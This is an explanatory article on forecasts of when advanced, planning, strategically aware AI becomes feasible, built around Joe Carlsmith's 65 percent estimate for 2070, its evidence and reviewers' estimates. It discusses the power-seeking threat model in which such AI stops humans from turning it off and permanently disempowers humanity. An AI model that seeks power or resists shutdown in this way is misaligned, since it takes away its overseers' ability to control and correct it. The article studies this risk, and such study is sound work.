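# Forecasts of when advanced, planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible

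## What is being forecast: advanced, planning, strategically aware AI

In April 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 65 percent chance that by 2070 it would be possible and financially feasible to build what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some of the work that brings power, make and carry out plans, and base those plans on a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining power (Carlsmith 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*). Reviewers of Carlsmith's report and a group of superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) later answered the same question, and their individual answers ranged from 5 percent to over 99 percent.

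Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and wrote the report to examine an argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. The first of the argument's six premises, on timelines, is that APS systems become feasible by 2070. The other five concern the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways, and what follows if people deploy ones that do. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplied these to get a probability of about 5 percent that all six are true. He raised this to above 10 percent in May 2022. He picked 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the outcome, and the year has no special role in the argument.

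Carlsmith also warned that he had not made the premises precise enough to "forecast" in the way that prediction markets require, so some of the spread in the answers is probably disagreement about what the words mean. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, for two readings of "strategic awareness", which Carlsmith averaged into a single row of numbers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

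### The three properties

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. The system must come close to fully automating the task, so a tool that only makes a good engineer faster does not count. It need not be good at everything on the list, so a program that outdid every human hacker but could not design a bridge would seem to meet the condition.

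"Today's world" here means the world of 2021. Carlsmith explained the choice in reply to Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report by answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Everyone else may have built up their defences by the time APS systems arrive, but systems with skills that would have been formidable in 2021 would still count as APS even if those skills then gave them rather little power.

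It is less clear whom the AI has to outperform. Garfinkel pointed out that individuals mostly don't do engineering on their own, because a project like the International Space Station took a network of thousands of people and many pieces of software. Carlsmith agreed, though he also remarks in his report that outperforming the best individual workers does not imply outperforming the best human organisations. The definition seems to allow forecasters to picture either an AI better than any single engineer or one that replaces the whole network, and those who picture the first are answering an easier question.

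Agentic planning means making and executing plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's central examples are human, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. The planner uses a model that links actions to outcomes, and picks actions whose outcomes score well on some criteria. Carlsmith allows any algorithm close enough to this that people can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it plans this way. The system's objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant, and it need not plan all the time. Even a system that can only answer questions may qualify.

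Carlsmith illustrated what counts as planning with systems that existed in 2021. MuZero, a DeepMind program, plans in this sense because it learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses the model to choose its moves. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, also plans, and as far as Carlsmith could tell, various self-driving cars do too. A thermostat keeps a room at one temperature but doesn't plan, because nothing inside it comes close to modelling the world and choosing among outcomes. The same is true of forest fires and balls rolling downhill. Carlsmith was less sure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. It carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he thought it an open question whether it acts on anything like a representation of long-term consequences. It was also unclear whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, plans. A model trained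 to predict human text might plan as it produces the text, and the text alone may not reveal whether it does.

A system is an agentic planner only if it generates plans in order to select outputs that promote its objectives. A language model that completes an excellent business plan from its opening line has generated a plan, but it does not qualify unless it did so for that purpose. Carlsmith deliberately excluded systems that merely generate plans. Garfinkel had proposed a shorter definition, on which an APS system is one that can accurately predict which actions would win it significant, lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that an oracle, a system that can work out plans without using them to pursue anything, would meet this definition.

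Garfinkel and Carlsmith also had different ideas of what planning is. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel treated planning as a way to improve a policy (the system's overall mapping from inputs to actions) by running simulations in place of real experience. He therefore could not see how a feedforward network, which passes information straight through, could plan if its weights were frozen after training, however large it was. For Carlsmith, planning is part of how a system decides what to do in a particular case. A network with fixed weights could simulate the results of several actions, compare them and act on the comparison without changing its policy. Some routes to very capable AI would probably never lead to an APS system on Garfinkel's view but could on Carlsmith's, which makes the event Carlsmith was forecasting somewhat easier to reach.

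Strategic awareness requires a planner's models to be broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. It comes in degrees, but as a rough standard, Carlsmith suggested that the system should be able to use its models to answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as humans can. AlphaGo and MuZero fall short because they model only the games they play. Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars also fall short, since they seem to combine route planning on a map with short-range predictions about the road. The system must also use these models when it plans, so a successor to GPT-3 might have a rich enough model of the world and still fall short if it didn't use that model to generate plans.

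Planning and strategic awareness don't require ambition. Garfinkel brought up the example of a couch potato who considers going to the gym and decides to stay in. Carlsmith accepted that this person is a strategically aware agentic planner. But the couch potato lacks advanced capabilities, and the forecast is about AI that has all three properties.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith still distinguished between being able to plan and having one's output driven by a plan, and noted that language models might have the first without the second. He also required a system to be coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose, without dropping it for other priorities. But he now thought that existing AI agents already met many of the agency and motivation conditions he considered necessary for an AI to seek power in the worrying way. If he is right, more of the forecast's remaining uncertainty is about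 advanced capabilities than was the case in 2021.

### One system or many

An APS system can consist of several programs. Carlsmith's example is a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One AI system predicts how a plan would affect earnings. Another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for further systems. No single component has the goal of maximising earnings within the law, but the combination exhibits agentic planning and strategic awareness with respect to that goal. It is therefore an APS system if it is also good enough at the job.

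Garfinkel thought this too broad. He expected AI systems to be quite modular in practice, and suggested a definition that would exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models. He thought such a network would be better understood by comparison with institutions than with human psychology, and that keeping humans in the loop might work much better. Carlsmith granted most of this. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that predicting its behaviour as if it were a very big human would often lead to mistakes. He still hesitated to narrow the definition, because he did not want people to conclude that modular AI would have none of the problems he described.

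The broad reading matters a lot for the date because it counts engineering that connects individually unremarkable systems, as well as a single very capable model. Two forecasters with identical expectations about AI research could give different probabilities simply because one of them had a single model in mind.

### "Possible and financially feasible"

The timelines premise concerns what people could build. It would still be true if people had the know-how and money to build APS systems but nobody did, or if governments banned the systems after engineers had learned how to make them. Carlsmith did not specify how much a system could cost and still be "financially feasible", so forecasters have had to decide whether one that only the richest companies or states could afford would count.

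Carlsmith's second premise is that there will be incentives to build APS systems, and he gave it 80 percent, assuming the first premise holds. He had doubts mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be that useful. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need them, at least at the levels of performance he saw in 2021, and perhaps an automated economy could run on specialised systems that don't together form a strategic planner. His definition of "incentives" was loose enough to cover side effects. If people will pay for tables and the cheapest ones are made of flammable wood, there are incentives in his sense to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants the flammability. Similarly, there could be incentives to build APS systems because the cheapest way to make some useful product involves building them.

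Multiplying the two numbers gives a 52 percent chance that APS systems are feasible by 2070 and that people have strong incentives to build them. This is still not the probability that someone has built one. Reading the 65 percent as "a 65 percent chance of APS systems by 2070" therefore mistakes a forecast of feasibility for a forecast that the systems will exist.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) takes the argument from a version that Carlsmith published in 2025. The first premise there is still that such systems become possible and financially feasible to build, with incentives as a separate step. This wording makes the forecast hard to score. A working APS system would show that building one is feasible, but without one, experts could dispute for years whether the engineering and budgets would have allowed somebody to build it.

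### Why the bar sits below AGI

Forecasts about advanced AI use several milestones, and Carlsmith considered the best-known ones before choosing his own.

High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is the milestone in a series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and added that for any occupation such machines "could be built". The later survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. So HLMI, like the timelines premise, is about what is feasible. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online edition of an expert survey from the early 2010s, used HLMI in a much weaker sense,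 for a machine able to practise most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Some people use the term for human-level AI, others for a human-like ability to learn new tasks, and Carlsmith observed that it sometimes just means "the big AI thing". A forecast of AGI is hard to interpret without the forecaster's definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

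Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effect, a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Carlsmith did not want this definition for his first premise because an AI takeover would itself be such a transition, and he was trying to forecast takeover from its causes.

He wanted to pick out systems capable enough that, if they sought power, people should take the possibility of human disempowerment seriously. He did not think this required AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. An AI that surpassed everyone at military strategy and hacking might be dangerous even if it was bad at plumbing. So he erred towards a threshold that is necessary for danger and accepted that it might not be sufficient, since some APS systems would not be very threatening, even together. He doubted that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient. When he wanted a more precise standard,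 he preferred one close to HLMI, but he thought the threat could arise before AI reached it.

A low bar for what counts as an APS system makes the first premise, on timelines, easier to satisfy, but the argument then depends more on the later premises. Someone can therefore give the timelines premise a high probability and still expect the first APS systems to be fairly harmless.

The definitions of APS systems and HLMI don't establish which must become feasible first, so forecasters have had to take a position on the order. On capabilities alone, APS systems would seem to have to come first, because they need to perform only "some set of tasks" rather than "every task". But the definition of HLMI doesn't require planning or strategic awareness, and it is at least conceivable that machines could do every job without any of them, alone or in combination, making plans that take power into account.

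### Reading a probability by a date

Carlsmith's 65 percent probability "by 2070" is cumulative, so it covers feasibility in any year up to then. The remaining 35 percent covers both "later" and "never". These numbers are subjective. Carlsmith called his estimates unstable, but gave them because he thought rough numbers communicate a best guess better than phrases like "significant risk".

A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance. In symbols, let F(t) be the probability that APS systems are feasible by year t. F can rise or stay flat as t increases, but it cannot fall. Carlsmith's estimate is F(2070) = 0.65, and the median is the year at which F reaches 0.5. Since 0.65 is more than 0.5, his estimate puts the median before 2070. It doesn't say how long before, because many different curves pass through the same point. Here are three imaginary forecasters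 who all agree with Carlsmith about 2070:

| Forecaster's view in 2021 | By 2035 | By 2055 | By 2070 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods will probably get there soon or else stall | 50% | 60% | 65% | 2035 |
| The chance is the same every year, about 2.1% if it has not happened yet | 26% | 52% | 65% | 2053 |
| Decades of groundwork come first, then rapid progress | 2% | 10% | 65% | about 2066 |

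The first and third forecasters would give very different advice about what to do in the 2020s, but they would give the same answer to a survey that asked only about 2070. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance by 2070 has a median after 2070, or no median if they think the event will probably never happen.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported an aggregate forecast, from 1,714 responses, of a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. This implies at least a 50 percent chance by 2070, but an exact figure requires an assumption about how the probability rises after 2047.

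Forecasts should also change as time passes. If five years go by without APS systems and the second forecaster in the table learns nothing else, that forecaster should lower the 2070 figure from 65 to about 61 percent, because fewer years remain. A forecaster who stays at 65 percent has become slightly more optimistic about the pace of progress. A probability that is already high can't rise much, even when the forecaster's view changes a lot. Someone at 90 percent for 2070 can move their median from 2045 to 2030 and add at most ten points to the 2070 figure.

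## April 2021: Carlsmith's 65 percent by 2070

Carlsmith spent less than a page on how likely APS systems were by 2070, and much of it lists other people's forecasts. His 65 percent came mainly from his own subjective forecast of where AI was heading, which he chose not to discuss in the report. He said only that it drew on recent studies at Open Philanthropy, expert opinion and his own opinion, and he invited readers who disagreed to use their own numbers. Readers can't check the 65 percent by redoing a calculation, but they can judge how far the forecasts he listed support it.

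Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower than 65 percent, but a probability below about 10 percent seemed to him "weirdly confident", and he didn't think the difficulty of such forecasts was a reason to assume a very low probability. That seems right, but uncertainty about what will happen over 49 years doesn't by itself justify 65 percent either, so the number has to depend on some evidence about AI.

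As evidence, he listed three studies by his Open Philanthropy colleagues Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and David Roodman, two questions on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, and the 2017 paper on the survey of AI researchers.

### Forecasting from computing power

Cotra's forecast is the closest to Carlsmith's. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone could afford that much. She labelled the draft a work in progress.

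She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 of them. Nobody knew how many it would take to train a transformative system, so she based several guesses on biology. Some start from the computing capacity of the human brain and vary with how far ahead the system has to plan, from seconds to years. The highest counts all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she spread 90 percent of her probability over these "anchors" and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

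This gives a probability distribution for the computation required with the methods of 2020. Better algorithms then bring the requirement down each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets push up the amount that a developer can afford. The forecast for year t is the probability that the two have met:

P(t) = Pr(computation required in year t ≤ computation affordable in year t)

The result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Carlsmith cited the model as giving more than 65 percent by 2070. In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra gave her original results as roughly 15 percent by 2036 and a median of about 2050, which she said had been close to her overall view at the time. By "transformative" she meant AI that makes the world economy grow by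 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate, according to a later Open Philanthropy report on economic growth.

The model estimates the chance that the necessary computation is affordable, not the chance that transformative AI exists. Cotra thought that her curve overstated the chance of transformative AI in 2030, understated it in 2100 and was about right for 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Presumably the early figures are too high because developers need more than computation, and the late ones are too low because by 2100 people may have found routes that the model leaves out. The model's focus on affordability suits Carlsmith's purposes, since his premise is also about what people could afford to build.

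In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, considered this the best available method for making a best guess about transformative AI. Its weakest part was probably the estimate of algorithmic progress, and Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on it. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image classifiers. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise the training of a system that doesn't exist yet.

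That assumption turned out to be far too cautious. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that in the model, effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 3.6-fold a year. The measured figure for the early 2020s was 10.7-fold, and most of the difference came from algorithms. Multiplying effective computation by a trillion takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Carlsmith could not have known this in April 2021, but his most important input was therefore biased towards late dates.

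Other critics objected to the model's structure. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that it mostly repackaged the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue, because if it does, even an absurdly large computing requirement eventually becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one was still useful because it turned them into dates. Nostalgebraist's objection does seem stronger for 2070 than for 2030, since the hardware trend has to last much longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expected AI much sooner, distrusted the biological anchors altogether and thought a new method would make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s. If he was right, 65 percent by 2070 was too low.

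### Forecasting from past failures and past growth

The other two Open Philanthropy studies make hardly any use of what AI systems can do.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year the field of AI began. Every year this person learns how much effort and computation went into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by some later year. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

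The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, this gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent for the period up to 2036. Davidson rejected this approach because it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year.

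He therefore let the chance on the first trial be some smaller number, 1/X. In the version he mostly used, the chance after n failures is then 1/(X + n), and the chance of getting through another m years without success is

(X + n − 1) / (X + n + m − 1)

To choose X, he considered how often comparable projects succeed, such as a serious scientific field's efforts to build an ambitious but feasible technology. He favoured first-year chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives a 363/379 chance of no AGI by 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is about 4 percent. Setting m to 50 extends the calculation to 2070 and gives about a 12 percent chance of AGI.

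Davidson also defined trials by growth in research effort or in the computation behind the largest AI systems, rather than by years. Both were growing fast, so a few years contained many trials, and the central estimates for 2036 rose to 8 percent using research effort and 15 percent using computation. After weighting the versions and assigning an initial 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent for 2036 and 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

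Davidson's central figure for 2100 is 20 percent, so his figure for 2070 can be no higher, which is far below Carlsmith's 65. The two don't contradict each other, because Davidson was calculating a starting point and deliberately left out all evidence about how close AI had come. Going from 20 to 65 percent raises the odds from 1:4 to 13:7. So for someone who starts with Davidson's prior and thinks APS systems are about as hard to build as AGI, reaching 65 percent takes evidence at least seven times more likely if the systems are feasible by 2070 than if they aren't. Carlsmith didn't give his own estimate of this factor, which is large but perhaps not unreasonable after a decade of deep learning.

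Davidson's study is also relevant to the remark about being "weirdly confident". His low-end inputs give only 5 percent by 2100, so a person who accepts them and isn't much impressed by recent AI could fall below Carlsmith's 10 percent without making an obvious mistake. But Davidson also found that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence against building it soon. A figure much under 5 percent for 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before anybody had tried to build AGI, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

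In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a growth model to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, the economy's growth rate tended to rise as the economy got bigger, unlike in exponential growth, where the doubling time is fixed.

He illustrates this with a simple economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output on its own, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input grows from 2 units to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36 units, compared with the fourfold growth of the first generation.

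In continuous time, this kind of growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman added random shocks to the model to represent events like the Black Death, and ran it forward from 2019. The median date of the "explosion" was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side, and the chance that it never comes was 1 in 10^69. He didn't take this literally, but concluded that if the long-run pattern continues, some kind of economic explosion will occur, most plausibly through AI. He also concluded that the human trajectory is unstable and could go down. When he added natural resources that the economy depletes, the boom ended in a collapse.

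There are good reasons to be cautious about Roodman's projection. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made a similar one for world population, evidently as a joke, and got an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Roodman's model also fits some of the past badly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual world output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The 16 years allow for random events and uncertainty about the fitted numbers, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

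Roodman's model of economic growth bears only indirectly on Carlsmith's forecast. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by another Open Philanthropy researcher, notes that the model implies a 50 percent chance of growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2043, a rate at the top of the range in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The post also offers an explanation of why growth hasn't sped up since about 1880. New ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires more and more people to look for them, and growth accelerates only if extra output leads to extra people, which it no longer does in rich countries. AI might restore this loop if money could buy artificial researchers, but then the forecast depends on when such AI becomes feasible, which is the question Carlsmith was trying to answer. Roodman's result makes an upheaval this century seem less outlandish,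 but it can give the 65 percent estimate little support beyond that.

### Asking forecasters and researchers

In mid-April 2021 the median forecast on Metaculus was a 54 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. These dates are earlier than Cotra's, but Metaculus defines both events more narrowly than their names suggest.

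The parity question comes from a Metaculus user, Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, and its test is an exam. Three expert interviewers question a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, for two hours. All of them may use the internet, and the interviewers pick questions that should favour the humans, according to the wording in Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*. A machine could do very well at this without being able to run a research project or plan a military campaign, and nothing in the format requires it to have thought about power. (The forecast has since risen to 96 percent.)

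The survey covers more ambitious milestones, but its results depend heavily on the wording. Katja Grace and colleagues ran it in May and June 2016. They invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them, or 21 percent, took part. Some answered questions about HLMI, the milestone that covers every task. Others first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then said when all occupations would be fully automatable. Within each group, half gave the years by which the event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening, and half gave the chance that it would happen by certain years.

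AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers, from which Carlsmith's figures for 2066 follow:

| Milestone | Respondents gave years for fixed probabilities | Respondents gave probabilities for fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% within 40 years, so more than 50% by 2066 | 30% within 40 years, so more than 30% by 2066 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% within 50 years, so 10% by 2066 | 3% within 50 years, so 3% by 2066 |

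The 30 percent figure is for 40 years because of a typing error in the survey, which should have asked those respondents about 50 years. The 50 percent figure is for 40 years because that was the median time the other respondents gave for an even chance.

The gap between the rows makes little sense. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, averaging over two ways of asking for dates, put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 45 years away and a 50 percent chance of full automation 122 years away. The median answers for the chance within 20 years were 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for full automation. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs makes people think of specific obstacles, but it isn't clear which set of answers is better.

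Forecasts also varied by where respondents had studied. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia collectively gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Citations and seniority made no clear difference. Carlsmith called the experts' views "notably inconsistent" and reasonably didn't think the specific numbers deserved much weight. The survey counts against the idea that researchers in general shared his 65 percent estimate, but it doesn't establish what they believed instead.

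### From the inputs to 65 percent

Lined up against 2070, the inputs cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent, and none of them is a forecast of APS systems:

| Input | Event | What it implies for 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Computation for transformative AI is affordable | Over 65% |
| Davidson | AGI, before any evidence about how close AI is | At most 20% |
| Roodman | World output "explodes" | Near certainty, if the model is right |
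| Metaculus | A machine passes the parity exam | At least 54%, the figure for 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI wording | Machines can do every task | Over 30% or over 50% (by 2066) |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations wording | Machines can do every job | About 3% or 10% (by 2066) |

Carlsmith's number happens to be almost the same as the one he took from Cotra, but using her figure for APS systems involves two further judgements. One is how likely APS systems are to be feasible if transformative AI is. The other is how likely they are to be feasible if it isn't. Suppose that transformative AI has a 65 percent chance by 2070, that APS systems would be feasible in 90 percent of those cases, and that they would be feasible in 20 percent of the rest. Then

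0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.655

and the result is again about 65 percent, because the two adjustments cancel. With 70 and 10 percent in place of 90 and 20 it would be 49 percent, and with 95 and 50 percent it would be 79. These numbers are only illustrations. Carlsmith published no such breakdown, so it isn't possible to tell whether he made the adjustments or thought the milestones were close enough to skip them.

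One reason for a high number is that programs that plan already existed in 2021, so if developers knew how to make AI good enough to transform the economy, they could probably also make some of it plan. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out that AI could be transformative by complementing humans at some tasks, without outperforming them at everything. This might happen without any system that fully automates science or strategy to the standard of the best humans.

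The most useful evidence for the second number may be the survey's question about automating the job of AI researcher, which Carlsmith didn't mention. That job seems closer to the bar for APS systems than "every task" does. According to AI Impacts, the median answer was a 50 percent chance within 50 years among respondents who named dates, and 10 percent within 50 years among those who named probabilities. So the answers don't clearly put even this narrower milestone above 50 percent, and these respondents weren't asked about planning or strategic awareness.

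The inputs also overlap. Cotra, Davidson and Roodman were colleagues, and Carlsmith had written Open Philanthropy's 2020 report on how much computation it would take to match the human brain, a quantity central to Cotra's model. When several people in one organisation arrive at similar dates, that is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. Carlsmith also acknowledged that most of the people he talked to about AI risk had been drawn to the subject because it worried them.

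Carlsmith's 65 percent seems reasonable for someone who trusted Cotra's approach and expected APS systems around the same time as transformative AI. Someone who gave more weight to Davidson's prior or to the occupations answers could have defended 30 percent from the same list. The Metaculus forecasts could support a higher number. If the yearly chance implied by their 54 percent by 2040 stayed the same afterward, the cumulative chance would be about 87 percent by 2070.

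### The 65 percent in the final estimate

The 65 percent is the first factor in Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk, which is the product of the probabilities of his six premises:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
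| Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

If someone is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, the first factor becomes 1 and the product rises by about half, to about 7.9 percent. That is the highest total possible without changing the other numbers. At 10 percent, the lowest figure that didn't seem weirdly confident to Carlsmith, the total would be 0.8 percent. Doubts about timelines can therefore lower the estimate much more than confidence can raise it. When Carlsmith moved his overall estimate above 10 percent in May 2022, he must have changed his mind about something besides the date.

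The other probabilities may also depend on when APS systems become feasible, though. In explaining the third premise, Carlsmith said that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim for. Someone who comes to expect APS systems in 2035 should expect much less progress by then, and should perhaps raise the 40 percent as well. Multiplying the probabilities does not account for this, because it treats feasibility in 2035 and feasibility in 2069 as the same event.

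When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the combined probability ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. To check whether the wording was influencing him, he also restated the argument with fewer premises and in positive terms, as reasons why things would be fine. The positive version gives a 35 percent chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070, which is consistent with his 65 percent but adds no support for it, because it restates the same judgement.

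### If the chance were the same every year

Carlsmith gave no probabilities for years before 2070, but one of the three imaginary forecasters above, the one who expects the same chance every year, can give a feel for what 65 percent might mean sooner. Call the yearly chance h. From 2021 to 2070 there are 49 years, and the chance that all of them pass without success has to be 35 percent:

(1 − h)^49 = 0.35, so h = 1 − 0.35^(1/49) ≈ 0.021

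If the annual chance is constant, 65 percent by 2070 works out to about 2.1 percent a year. By 2036, after 15 years, the cumulative chance is 1 − 0.979^15, or about 27 percent. It passes 50 percent after a little over 32 years, which puts the median near 2053.

Carlsmith did not assume a constant rate, and his main source suggests a different curve. Here it is next to Cotra's forecast of transformative AI:

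| By | Constant yearly chance | Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 19% | 10% |
| 2036 | 27% | about 15% |
| 2052 | 49% | 50% |
| 2070 | 65% | over 65% |
| 2100 | 82% | almost 80% |

The constant rate gives nearly twice Cotra's probability for the first 15 years, but the two columns are nearly the same from the 2050s on. Her figures imply a chance of about 1 percent a year in the 2020s, nearly 3 percent a year from 2031 to 2052 and about 2 percent a year after that. The chance is highest in the middle period because that is when the amount of computation people can afford passes through the range she thought most likely to contain the amount required. In Davidson's version with calendar years as trials, the yearly chance only falls, because each failure is a reason to think the problem is harder.

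## 2021 to 2023: reviewers' estimates from 10 to over 99 percent

Open Philanthropy asked various people to review Carlsmith's report, and Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews with some of his replies. The reviewers' answers to the timelines question range from 10 percent to over 99 percent. Their median is 70 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 65 percent.

Most reviewers filled in a questionnaire. Open Philanthropy asked them to read the report and then give a rough probability for each of the six premises. It explained that you think an event is less than 10 percent likely if you would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die comes up 1 than when the event happens.

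Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, sent free-form comments instead. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives his probabilities for a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from the report's appendix. The timelines premise is the same in both versions.

The twelve reviewers aren't a sample of any larger group, so the median depends a lot on whom Open Philanthropy happened to ask. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy had approached a few people because it expected them to have well-developed views that were more optimistic or more pessimistic than his, so some of the spread is by design. It approached others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react,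 and some came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. When a reader expressed surprise at the lack of mainstream machine learning researchers, Carlsmith said he would like more reviews from them, but that their reactions hadn't been the priority.

The reviews also come from different times. Leopold Aschenbrenner dated his August 2021, while Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. Without those two additions, the median is still 70 percent. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist who works on AI, declined to have the review published in this form.

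| Reviewer | Background | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics | 10% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics researcher | 25% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher | 30% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher | 55% | 3.5% |
| Eli Lifland (added 2022) | Forecaster | 65% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 65% | 9% |
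| Ben Levinstein (added 2023) | Philosopher | 75% | 12% |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher | 75% | 0.00002% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI timelines researcher | 77% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | AI safety researcher | 85% | Over 77% |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer on an AI research team | 90% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist | Over 99% | Under 0.001% |

The last row is uncertain because Anonymous 2's answer is ambiguous. It may have been "more than .99%", which taken literally is about 1 percent. On that reading, the estimates would run from about 1 to 90 percent and the median would be 65 percent.

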